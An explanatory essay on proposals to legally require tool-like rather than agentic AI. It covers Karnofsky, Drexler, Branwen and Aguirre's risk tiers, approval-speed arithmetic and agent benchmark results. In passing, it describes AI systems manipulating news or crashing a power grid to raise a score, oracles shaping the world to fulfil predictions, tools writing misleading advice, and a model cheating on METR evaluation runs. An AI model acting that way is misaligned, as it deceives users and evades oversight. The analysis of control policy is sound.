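# Requiring tool-like AI by law when AI agents are more competitive

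## What is tool-like AI, and why would it need a law?

Tool-like AI is artificial intelligence that informs people or carries out limited tasks for them, while a person makes the important decisions. Its advocates usually call it "tool AI" and contrast it with agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human involvement. Many AI products fall somewhere between the two. Since 2023, some researchers and campaigners have asked governments to keep the most capable systems tool-like by law, because they think powerful agents are hard to control and expect companies to build them anyway. Such a rule, or "mandate", could be a ban, a cap on computing power, a liability rule or a condition on government contracts.

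### Tools, oracles and agents

Three imaginary travel assistants draw on the same timetables and fares. The *listing assistant* takes a destination and a date and returns a ranked list of flights. The *approval assistant* picks a flight and fills in the passenger's details, but pays only when the traveller presses a button. The *trip agent* takes one instruction, such as to get the traveller to a conference in Lisbon for under €900. It then plans the route, buys the tickets, reserves a hotel and rebooks if the airline cancels, all without further input from the traveller.

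The listing assistant is clearly a tool, and the trip agent is clearly an agent. The approval assistant does nearly all the work that the trip agent does, but it still counts as tool-like because the traveller commits the money.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the distinction in May 2012 in a post on the forum LessWrong. The main example was Google Maps, which scores many routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. On this account a tool and an agent share their first step. Both take a data set D and calculate which action scores highest on some parameter P:

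A* = the action A that maximises P(A), given D

The tool then displays A*, with its likely consequences and the close alternatives, whereas the agent executes it. For the travel assistants, D is the timetables and fares, P might combine price and journey time, and A* is the best itinerary. Programmers can build either a tool or an agent wherever they can separate the calculation from the execution.

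Karnofsky concluded from this that a program whose last instruction is to display its results may rank the options badly, but there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone deliberately. An agent, however, can raise its score by changing the world, and some of the changes that raise it most may be ones its owner never wanted. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) gave the example of a trained system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could profit by betting that a share price will fall and then manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

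However, the reassurance about tools depends on what P measures. If the owner of the listing assistant trains it to maximise bookings, its score rises whenever travellers accept its suggestions, so it may score higher by writing misleading descriptions. Drexler acknowledged that competition could favour systems that produce appealing advice rather than good advice.

An oracle is a system that only answers questions. A travel oracle would answer "what is the cheapest way to reach Lisbon by Thursday noon?", so from the outside it would look much like the listing assistant. Karnofsky distinguished the two because writers on AI risk then tended to picture an oracle as an agent in a box, with goals of its own, from which people extract answers by force. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises several dangers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw in oracles. For instance,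 an oracle might nudge its users towards easy questions, or alter the world so that its predictions come true more often. Since 2023, policy writers have used the word more loosely, for any capable system that answers questions but does not act.

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat it as a decision about the user's role and adapt a scale of five levels. At level one, a person commands each sub-task. At level two, the person and the system share the work. At level three, the system leads the planning but checks its direction with the person. At level four, the system does the work and pauses for approval before any step with serious consequences. At level five, the person only monitors. Safin and Balta use a separate scale for agency, which they define as what a system can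 perceive and affect. It runs from summarising a supplied text to making payments that are costly to undo.

On the autonomy scale, the listing assistant is at level one, the approval assistant at level four and the trip agent at level five. The approval assistant and the trip agent can take the same actions, including buying a non-refundable ticket, but the approval assistant pauses for the traveller's approval first. A traveller who tires of pressing the button and tells the approval assistant to go ahead with anything under €500 removes most of that pause without changing the underlying model.

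"Tool-like" describes a system in use, including its settings and its user's habits, and it is a matter of degree. Karnofsky noted that the same software can run in either mode. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could as easily have had it display its top candidate answers with a score for each. Karnofsky also expected people to stop reviewing some steps once those steps had proved reliable, which would make a system gradually less tool-like.

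Some advocates consider more than autonomy. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. By that standard, an auction-bidding bot counts as a tool even though it acts on its own, because it does only one thing. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, Aguirre adds that tools are not automatically safe, comparing them to chainsaws.

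### Two ways to build the same assistant

A company could build any of these assistants in two ways, and the choice affects how well anyone can check what the product is doing.

One way to build it is to assemble it from parts. A language model turns the traveller's request into cities, dates and a budget. Ordinary code sends these to a flight-search service. Another model ranks the results, a simple rule removes anything over budget, and the program shows the traveller what remains. The scaffold is the ordinary software that gives each model its task, tools and memory, and controls when each model runs again. The whole is a compositional system, meaning one that developers assemble from bounded parts, none of which is a general agent alone. People can inspect what the parts of such a system pass to each other.

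The other way is to train a single model on the entire job. Developers have it attempt many thousands of complete trips on simulated booking sites, score each attempt by whether the traveller arrived on time and within budget, and adjust the model's parameters to make successful sequences of actions more likely. This is reinforcement learning on whole tasks, and it produces an end-to-end trained agent. Developers don't specify the order of the steps, so the model learns its own way of planning, which exists only as a very large set of numbers.

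An end-to-end trained agent still needs some scaffold, because software has to carry out its clicks and payments, but its plan is in the trained parameters rather than in code that people wrote. Having a scaffold doesn't make a system tool-like. In 2023 programmers were already turning chat models, which by themselves only produce text, into simple agents by running them in a loop that supplied a goal, a web browser and the model's previous output.

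Safety researchers thought compositional systems were easier to inspect, even though the models inside them are opaque. Drexler made the argument most fully. People may not understand how a network represents what it has learned, but they can know what went into it, and a component cannot pass on information it never received. They can also monitor what components send each other. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would raise no concern by calling on services for food preparation and delivery, but a call to services for synthesising neurotoxins should trigger a warning, whether or not anyone can read the system's internal state. Engineers can also test each part separately. End-to-end training tends to remove these ways of checking a system, since it leaves no identifiable part that does the ranking or the budgeting.

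It also weakens the separation Karnofsky relied on. An operator can still require the traveller to approve each payment an end-to-end trained agent tries to make, but the traveller won't necessarily see the scoring that led to the proposed payment.

In arguing for composition, Drexler assumed that the parts would be narrow, so that a vision system, for example, would reliably lack any skill at proving theorems. General-purpose language models fit that assumption badly. If developers use the same large model for every part, each part has some knowledge of chemistry, programming and persuasion, even if its job doesn't need it. The messages between the parts remain readable, but no one can assume that a given part lacks a given skill. Drexler also conceded that some arrangements of well-behaved components could produce unexpected problematic behaviour. The argument therefore supports composition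 as a way to improve monitoring, and it is stronger when the parts are narrower.

### Why the safer design may lose

Suppose two companies sell the approval assistant and have 1,000 customers each. One switches to the trip agent, and 600 of its rival's customers move over because the agent doesn't require them to read itineraries and press buttons. The first company now has 1,600 customers and the rival has 400. The rival then switches too, and the market returns to 1,000 each. The numbers are invented, but they show how each company can gain by switching, whatever the other does. After both switch, neither has more customers than it started with, and every customer uses a product that is harder to supervise.

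The competitiveness gap is what a developer or user gives up in capability, speed or cost by choosing the safer, tool-like design over an agent. No law is needed if the gap is zero or negative, because the tool-like product sells on its merits. If the gap is positive, a developer who adopts the safer design alone loses business to those who do not. Solving this requires either making tool-like systems as good and as cheap as agents or imposing a rule on everyone who competes for the same customers.

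Unlike a technical improvement, a rule does not narrow the gap between tools and agents. Travellers still get less convenience than a trip agent would give them, and no rival may offer them more. In a real market, the companies would lose something too, since a good trip agent would attract people who had never used a travel assistant. A mandate therefore has to be justified by harm that buyers and sellers do not take into account when they make a deal, such as accidents that hurt strangers or, in the advocates' main worry, a loss of human control over very capable systems. Keep The Future Human acknowledges that cures for diseases will take longer to arrive without more powerful AI.

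A rule also has to cover all the relevant competitors. Keep The Future Human points out that a developer can generally avoid a local ban by moving elsewhere, and therefore treats outright prohibition as largely an international matter.

### From design advice to policy demand

The early advocates of tool AI did not think they needed a law. Karnofsky assessed the Singularity Institute, a small charity that wanted to work out how to give a future superhuman AI goals compatible with human welfare. Karnofsky thought the plan would very probably fail, and put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if a hundred outstanding experts had checked the design. Tools looked like a better course, and they also looked like the natural one because practically all existing software could run as a tool.

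People had already objected to Karnofsky that someone would build an agent to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. Karnofsky replied that a programmer reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to apply a theory of benevolent goals either, and that the appropriate remedy would be "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs". The post did not develop this suggestion, but it is an early form of the idea of a mandate.

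Drexler's 2019 report, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the preference for tools to a whole economy. In this model, which Drexler called Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of bounded services would together supply everything people hoped to get from a single superintelligent agent. The services would cover translation, design, planning and much else, including building new services. Agents would be one product among others, and the incentive to build dangerous, self-transforming ones would be "remarkably small".

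In discussing competition, Drexler distinguished tactical decisions from strategic ones. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, the need for speed pushes people to hand over control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions could equally well propose excellent options for a person to choose from. Leaders would therefore lose little by keeping their authority. The argument is plausible for heads of government and company boards, but it covers much less of ordinary commerce, where work such as booking travel consists of many small decisions that are tedious to approve and do little harm if wrong. Branwen, by contrast, argued in his essay that agents would beat tools on both economic value and intelligence.

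The discussion turned to policy with the arrival of general-purpose language models. In November 2023 Aguirre posted the essay that later grew into *Keep the Future Human*, and revised it in February 2024. In it, Aguirre proposed hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train and run AI systems. Karnofsky and Drexler had advised builders, but Aguirre addressed governments, assuming that builders would not stop by themselves. In the March 2025 edition, Aguirre reported that the major companies were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent".

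Governments have four main ways to keep AI tool-like. A prohibition bans building or releasing systems that combine too much autonomy with too much capability. A compute cap sets a legal limit on the computation used to train or run a system. Keep The Future Human proposes enforcing this limit through hardware as well as law. Liability makes developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems pay for the harm they cause even if they took every care, while safe harbours keep developers of weaker or smaller systems under the ordinary rules on fault. Government purchasing creates demand for controllable systems where private buyers would prefer agents.

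## How much do tools give up against agents?

A tool-like system may work more slowly than an agent, because it waits for a person, and it may be less capable, because it never learned by acting. Branwen argued both points in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* and expected buyers to prefer agents unless the agents were considerably worse. The delay is easy to calculate and depends mostly on how often a person has to approve something, but the loss of capability is harder to establish.

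### What approval does to speed

Branwen's argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up one step of a process, the remaining steps take up more of the total time, so further improvements to that step help less. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading program. However good the software becomes, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, a limit that doesn't apply to a rival without an overseer.

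Suppose an agent does office work at 100 steps an hour, or 0.6 minutes a step, and a reviewer needs two minutes for each approval. The agent waits during each review. If the reviewer approves one step in every *k*, then

steps per hour = 60 / (0.6 + 2/*k*)

When the reviewer must approve every step, each step takes 2.6 minutes, so the agent completes 23 an hour. When the reviewer must approve only one step in ten, ten steps take 8 minutes, or 75 steps an hour. When the reviewer checks only the result of a 100-step job, the job takes 62 minutes, or 97 steps an hour. The right-hand column below is for an agent ten times as fast.

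| What the reviewer approves | Agent capable of 100 steps an hour | Agent capable of 1,000 steps an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 23 | 29 |
| One step in ten | 75 | 231 |
| Only the result of 100 steps | 97 | 750 |
| Nothing | 100 | 1,000 |

When every step needs approval, the faster agent gets only about a quarter more done than the slower one. Without approvals, the slower agent would do about four times as much work, and the faster agent about 34 times as much. The gap between working with and without approvals therefore grows as agents speed up, even if reviewers work at the same pace. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, agents are already typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete.

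An employer can recover some of the loss by giving each reviewer several agents, so that reviewers don't sit idle. A reviewer can make 30 approvals an hour, which covers 30 steps if every step needs approval, 300 if one in ten does, and 3,000 if only the results of 100-step jobs do. At the slower agent's pace, the reviewer could keep three agents fully busy by approving one step in ten, or 30 by approving only results. The cost of the tool-like arrangement is then mainly the reviewer's wages.

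But two minutes is rarely enough to check 100 steps of work. A final review longer than 20 minutes slows the original agent down more than approving one step in ten does.

The example also ignores mistakes. Suppose that one step in 50 is wrong, that one wrong step ruins the job, and that the reviewer catches every mistake. An agent that runs 100 steps before anyone checks its work will finish a job without mistakes only 13% of the time, or about 13 useful steps an hour. Approving every step yields nearly 23. If only one step in 100 is wrong, 37% of jobs have no mistakes, and reviewing just the result yields about 35 useful steps an hour. So frequent approval can increase output while an agent is unreliable, but reduce it as the agent improves.

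Branwen described this change in "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Later, players left most moves to the programs and chose among their suggestions. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so it is a better guide to similar work than to management or medicine.

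### Whether acting makes a system more capable

Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always do nothing but communicate, in which case it is a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Branwen acknowledged that this proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also doesn't rule out that the best tool is equally good, so most of the essay explains why making choices helps a system learn.

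The clearest example of what tools give up is the ability to choose their own data. Suppose a program has to find the highest fare a traveller will accept, somewhere between €0 and €1,000, to within about €1. If it learns from answers to randomly chosen fares, it needs on the order of 1,000 answers before one of the fares is likely to be close enough to the limit. If it chooses each fare itself, it can halve the remaining range every time and needs only about ten answers. On simple problems of this kind, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

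The same reasoning applies to computation and experiments. A system can spend longer on hard inputs than on easy ones, and a learning algorithm can search for better network designs than people would write by hand. Some skills are almost impossible to learn from a fixed set of examples. Branwen pointed out that a record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, whereas a robot that tries its own movements can build on its best attempts. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself. Branwen conceded that such methods are harder to build and can need much more computation for training.

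Most of these choices occur during training or inside the program and don't require the finished product to spend money or send messages without approval. A company could let an algorithm choose its own training examples and then sell the listing assistant. AlphaGo, for example, learned by acting, yet Keep The Future Human places it among the least problematic kinds of AI because it is narrow and very controllable. Branwen's argument about learning is stronger when a system can gain the relevant experience only by attempting long, realistic tasks, because that training produces an end-to-end trained agent.

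The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted that agents would be useful and did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. Barak disagreed about where the intelligence comes from. In this account, a language model such as GPT-3.5 consists of an "intelligence forklift", which learned to predict the next word in a fixed body of text, and a light "adapter", which turns the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. Learning to predict took 99.9% of the computation. Barak's reason is that a developer who wants to adjust a model 3.6 trillion times cannot practically have it act and wait for a reward each time.

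If Barak is right, a company that sells only tools can still have the most intelligent model. But a light adapter that takes a small share of the computation may still add much of the usefulness, for example by letting a model make a booking instead of only describing one. Barak was also writing about an early generation of chatbots. Reinforcement learning has since driven gains in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in the same two fields, where software can check the answers. It found no similar acceleration on a test that gives models no external tools, and suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that setting. This is weak evidence, because the data for that test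 covered only about a year before the change.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks on which models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Models such as GPT-5.5 were right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. Agents that can reason and use software manage tasks that take people many hours. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't give an exact ratio, but models can evidently do much more when they work through a problem in many steps than when they answer in one pass. However, a system can reason for an hour and then only display its answer, so slow, thorough tools benefit from this as much as agents do.

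### What agents can do by themselves

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with a paid professional's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version at least as good. The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. According to Human Progress, the record then rose to 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6 and to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score was roughly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. Part of the rise came from stronger scaffolds, the software surrounding the model, which the testers used with some of the newer models.

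A client who gave 100 such projects to Fable 5 could expect about 16 acceptable results, and someone would have to inspect all 100 to find them. For this kind of work, having a person approve the final result costs little compared with the project and keeps most of the failures from reaching customers.

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then fits a curve to each agent's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, measured by how long it takes people, not how long the agent runs.

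*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated these measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Only five of the 228 tasks in the earlier set take people 16 hours or more, according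 to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, argued that tenfold increases in the time a task takes a human are not all equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

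Agents do less well on the work that employees give them. OpenAI found that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate.

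The shortfall is larger for anyone who needs reliable results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-based projections with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September, the projection at 80% success was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

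Mathematics suits autonomous work better because software can check a proof written in a formal language. The Rundown AI reports that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs.

A proof checker examines every step mechanically, so people don't have to approve each line of the proof. They do have to confirm that the theorem and its definitions express what mathematicians mean, and they still have to check any result without a complete formal proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

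All these figures describe agents working alone or under broad direction. They don't measure what people could have achieved with the same models in tool-like form, which the competitiveness gap depends on. A direct test would randomly assign the same tasks to three groups: an agent working alone, people who approve the agent's important steps, and people who can only ask the model questions. Researchers would compare quality, time and total cost.

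METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to this design. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the trial measured how much a better model helps the people using it. Measuring the value of autonomy would require giving every group the same model.

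Such trials are becoming harder to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that its comparison of software developers with and without AI was probably missing the most active users of AI. Some developers also said they attempted different kinds of tasks when they had agents. A trial with a fixed list of tasks would then miss part of agents' value.

### How much people still contribute

If human review is the slowest part of a process, faster AI should produce much more intermediate work but only slightly more finished work. OpenAI expects something like this in its own research. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by the company's account, agents were doing three days of work for every day its researchers did. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI added that its researchers were writing code faster and running more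 experiments, but it did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks. Human review may be one of them.

At Anthropic, the overall effect already appears to be large. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

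OpenAI's figures show roughly how much time closer supervision would take. In October, its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or 4,560 steps at the earlier example's rate of 100 steps an hour. At two minutes per approval, a researcher would need 152 hours to approve every step from one day, but about an hour and a half to approve one result per 100 steps. Running time is a poor measure of useful output, and the researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. Still, in a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

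In September, OpenAI described agents that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to deploy systems. Some of this work might count as tool-like. The gap between this arrangement and full autonomy is small today, but the gap between either of them and step-by-step approval is very large.

### What society would forgo

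Aguirre accepts that agents are commercially attractive but argues that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by forgoing artificial general intelligence. People have barely begun to exploit existing systems. Many of the best systems for speech, images and scientific prediction are fairly narrow and need much less computation than the systems he wants to prohibit. The world also already has millions of capable scientists and doctors, who could do far more with better tools.

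This claim can be true even if tools lose badly in the market. When a travel company wins 600 customers from a rival, the rival's loss is not a loss to society. Similarly, part of an employer's gain from using an agent is wages that someone else no longer receives. Keep The Future Human predicts that with limits on AI, agents would wholly replace many fewer jobs, though they would still displace a great deal of work. By requiring tools, society gives up the extra work that agents would have done, minus the harm they would have caused.

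The extra work that agents do is worth most where labour is scarce and results are easy to verify, as in formal proof. People are slow at writing proofs that a computer can check, so without agents many might never be written. A rule that allowed agents to run for long periods between human decisions could still permit this work, because a proof checker tests the result. A rule requiring human approval of each step would prevent most of it.

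In medicine, the main drawback of relying on tools is delay. Aguirre replies that the benefits remain available, since people can build more powerful systems once they know how to do so safely. Future patients could still benefit, but waiting doesn't help those who die in the meantime. How many people this affects depends on how much agents would speed up research as a whole. If clinical trials and human checking limit the speed of research, faster analysis would bring cures only slightly sooner. OpenAI expects bottlenecks even in AI research, where experiments run on computers. Bottlenecks are likely to matter more in drug development, where trials on patients take years.

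### Where the gap is large and which way it is moving

Agents have their greatest advantage over step-by-step tools in fast work made up of many small, reversible actions, especially where software can check the outcome. Examples include trading, routine programming and formal proof. In programming and proof, a company can recover most of the lost speed by letting the system run and having a person approve the result. This doesn't work in trading, because the money has already moved by the time anyone reviews the result.

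Tools perform nearly as well as agents, or even better, where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In such work, a person who chooses the direction improves the result as well as supervising it. Requiring human approval also sacrifices little when decisions are rare and hard to reverse, as Drexler argues about strategic decisions.

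Systems that need frequent approval are falling further behind agents. Agents are completing longer tasks, and as they become more reliable, they make fewer of the errors that made approval worthwhile. Their judgment is improving too. Newsroom America reports that METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But Naam's comparison suggests that progress is much slower on real work than on benchmarks, and in November METR (2026) thought, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

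Approving only results takes little effort for now, but the effort will grow as agents produce more than people can read. Reviewers will then have to check less of the work or rely on other AI systems to check it.

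## What have advocates asked governments to require?

None of the best-known proposals since 2024 would require AI systems to get a person's approval before they act, for example before they spend money or send messages. Several would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and let companies sell anything short of it. Others would allow any design whose developer can show that people control it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, from March 2025, is the most detailed proposal and comes closest to regulating design.

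### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he considers this combination dangerous. People have all three properties, and he argues that a machine with all three could replace them outright. A system that lacks one can still count as a tool, though he expects systems with two to need a great deal of care.

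*Keep the Future Human* defines strong autonomy, generality and intelligence in its appendixes. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 does not. A system is strong in generality if it has a wide range of uses, handles tasks its developers did not train it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does not. A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, at a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's later model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

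Aguirre's definition also covers what someone could easily make a system do. Suppose a company builds the approval assistant, which prepares a booking but waits for the traveller to pay, on a general model that matches experts in many fields. A programmer could remove the payment button in minutes, and the assistant would then book whole trips alone. Under the definition, it is therefore already strong in all three properties, even while the button is in place.

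A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind Aguirre's essay, had proposed nearly the same definitions in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), but without that clause. Under the institute's definitions, the button might be enough to make the assistant weak in autonomy.

Keep the Future Human uses "narrow" only for systems that developers designed and trained for a fixed, limited set of tasks. A general model sold only as a travel assistant would probably not qualify.

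Aguirre concedes that the three properties are hard to keep apart. Greatly increasing one tends to raise the others, and an extremely general and capable system may be easy to turn into an agent. He suggests training models to be deliberately weak at planning, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals, is a fuller attempt to separate capability from agency.

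### The five risk tiers

Aguirre turns the three properties into a licensing system with five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. Up to RT-3, the tier is the number of properties in which the system is strong:

tier = A + G + I

A system scores one point for each of three properties in which it is strong: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold scores 1, for intelligence. The Future of Life Institute gives o3 a 2 because it considers o3 general and intelligent but not autonomous. A system that exceeds either of two legal caps on computation goes into RT-4.

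The developer needs an approved safety case from RT-2 upwards, and sometimes in RT-1. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
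| RT-3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus specifications such as controllability and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Only RT-4 is a prohibition, and governments could lift it by international agreement. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) separates developments that governments must prevent, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from those they can manage. A prohibition needs a precise definition, so he ties it to a quantity of computation. Regulators can handle grey areas in the lower tiers case by case.

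Under Aguirre's proposal, a company could build a general, expert-level agent if it satisfied the authorities before training and again before release. He wants the first check before training because a finished system is hard to keep out of use. Its owner has spent heavily on it and will press to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. Models that anyone can download would get no exemption, and regulators would have to assume that users will remove whatever safeguards they can.

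The tiers give companies a reason to stay out of RT-3 but let them choose how. The maker of a general expert agent can move down to RT-2 by making the system passive, as someone who wants human approval would hope, or by keeping it autonomous and making it narrow. For example, a program that outperforms every human trader and trades without anyone's approval is also in RT-2. Aguirre's scheme thus treats Karnofsky's kind of tool, which displays its answer and leaves the action to a person, as only one of several acceptable products.

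Counting properties is also a rough way to measure danger. Keep the Future Human lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without knowing the rules in advance, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That would put it in the RT-2 tier with o3, and DeepMind would need an audited safety case for a program that plays games. A narrow and passive system with expert knowledge of viruses would have only one of the three properties. Aguirre recognises this second problem and suggests putting such a system in a higher tier. Regulators would then need a list of dangerous subjects as well as the three properties.

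### General systems built from limited parts

Keep The Future Human allows for compositional systems, in which some parts might be opaque but none would come close to AGI. Only the whole system would be highly general and highly capable, and people would keep it under strict control. Aguirre credits Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, among other work, with developing the idea in detail.

The difficulty is that a system may have all three properties even though none of its parts does. Suppose a company combines a language model that understands most requests but is expert in little, dozens of expert programs that each do a single job, such as planning routes or drafting contracts, and a payment program that acts on its own but only pays bills. Each part is strong in one property, so each would be in RT-1 if the company released it separately. A scaffold then sends every request to the right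 expert program, pays for the result and starts the next step without asking anyone. The combined system can act on its own at an expert level across a wide range of work.

Aguirre's definitions apply to systems, so the assembled system belongs in RT-3. Keep the Future Human also counts computation for the system as a whole, and the total for any output includes the training of every network that contributed to it, so building a system from parts does not exempt it. Such a system stays out of RT-3 only if its scaffold stops at the important decisions and waits for a person, and the scaffold is the part that programmers can most easily rewrite.

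Aguirre would require guarantees from developers of systems with some autonomy. They would have to state the probability that a system will exceed its limits and justify that figure. He hopes that developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that the software around a model has certain properties, such as letting a person shut it down.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, was more worried by the same architecture. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he predicted that the first AGI would be a hybrid, with a scaffold connecting language models to long-term memory, databases and code compilers. He thought research on controlling such hybrids was too primitive to call a coherent field.

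The two views are compatible. The connections where engineers can install monitors also let the system do more, and a company in a hurry may leave the monitors out.

Aguirre admits that modular systems might take more engineering work than one large network. He expects compute caps to offset this, since a developer barred from training a larger network has more reason to combine smaller ones. In this part of the plan, the law would affect which design performs better as well as which designs companies may sell.

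### Standards that a controllable agent could meet

In an October 2024 essay, Tegmark proposed building tool AI at full speed under national safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. He offered this as an alternative to the "entente" strategy, which he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RAND Corporation. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would seek a clear military lead by securing its chip supply, developing AI quickly and blocking its adversaries' access. Tegmark argued that China would then race too, that both sides would cut corners on safety, and that whoever finished first would lose control of its AI.

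Tegmark counts as a tool any AI that people can control and that serves a particular purpose, whether or not a person makes the important decisions. Self-driving cars qualify, and so does today's military AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of it. AGI doesn't qualify, but only because nobody knows how to control it. It would be treated like a drug awaiting approval, and a company that learned how to control it could sell it at a great profit. For AGI that might prove uncontrollable, the standards would cover development as well as sale, as they do for biological work that could start a pandemic.

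Tegmark's standards would therefore specify the result developers must achieve and let them choose the design. In Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he also likened AGI to human cloning and bioweapons, a comparison that doesn't fit this approach because governments have banned both rather than licensing them.

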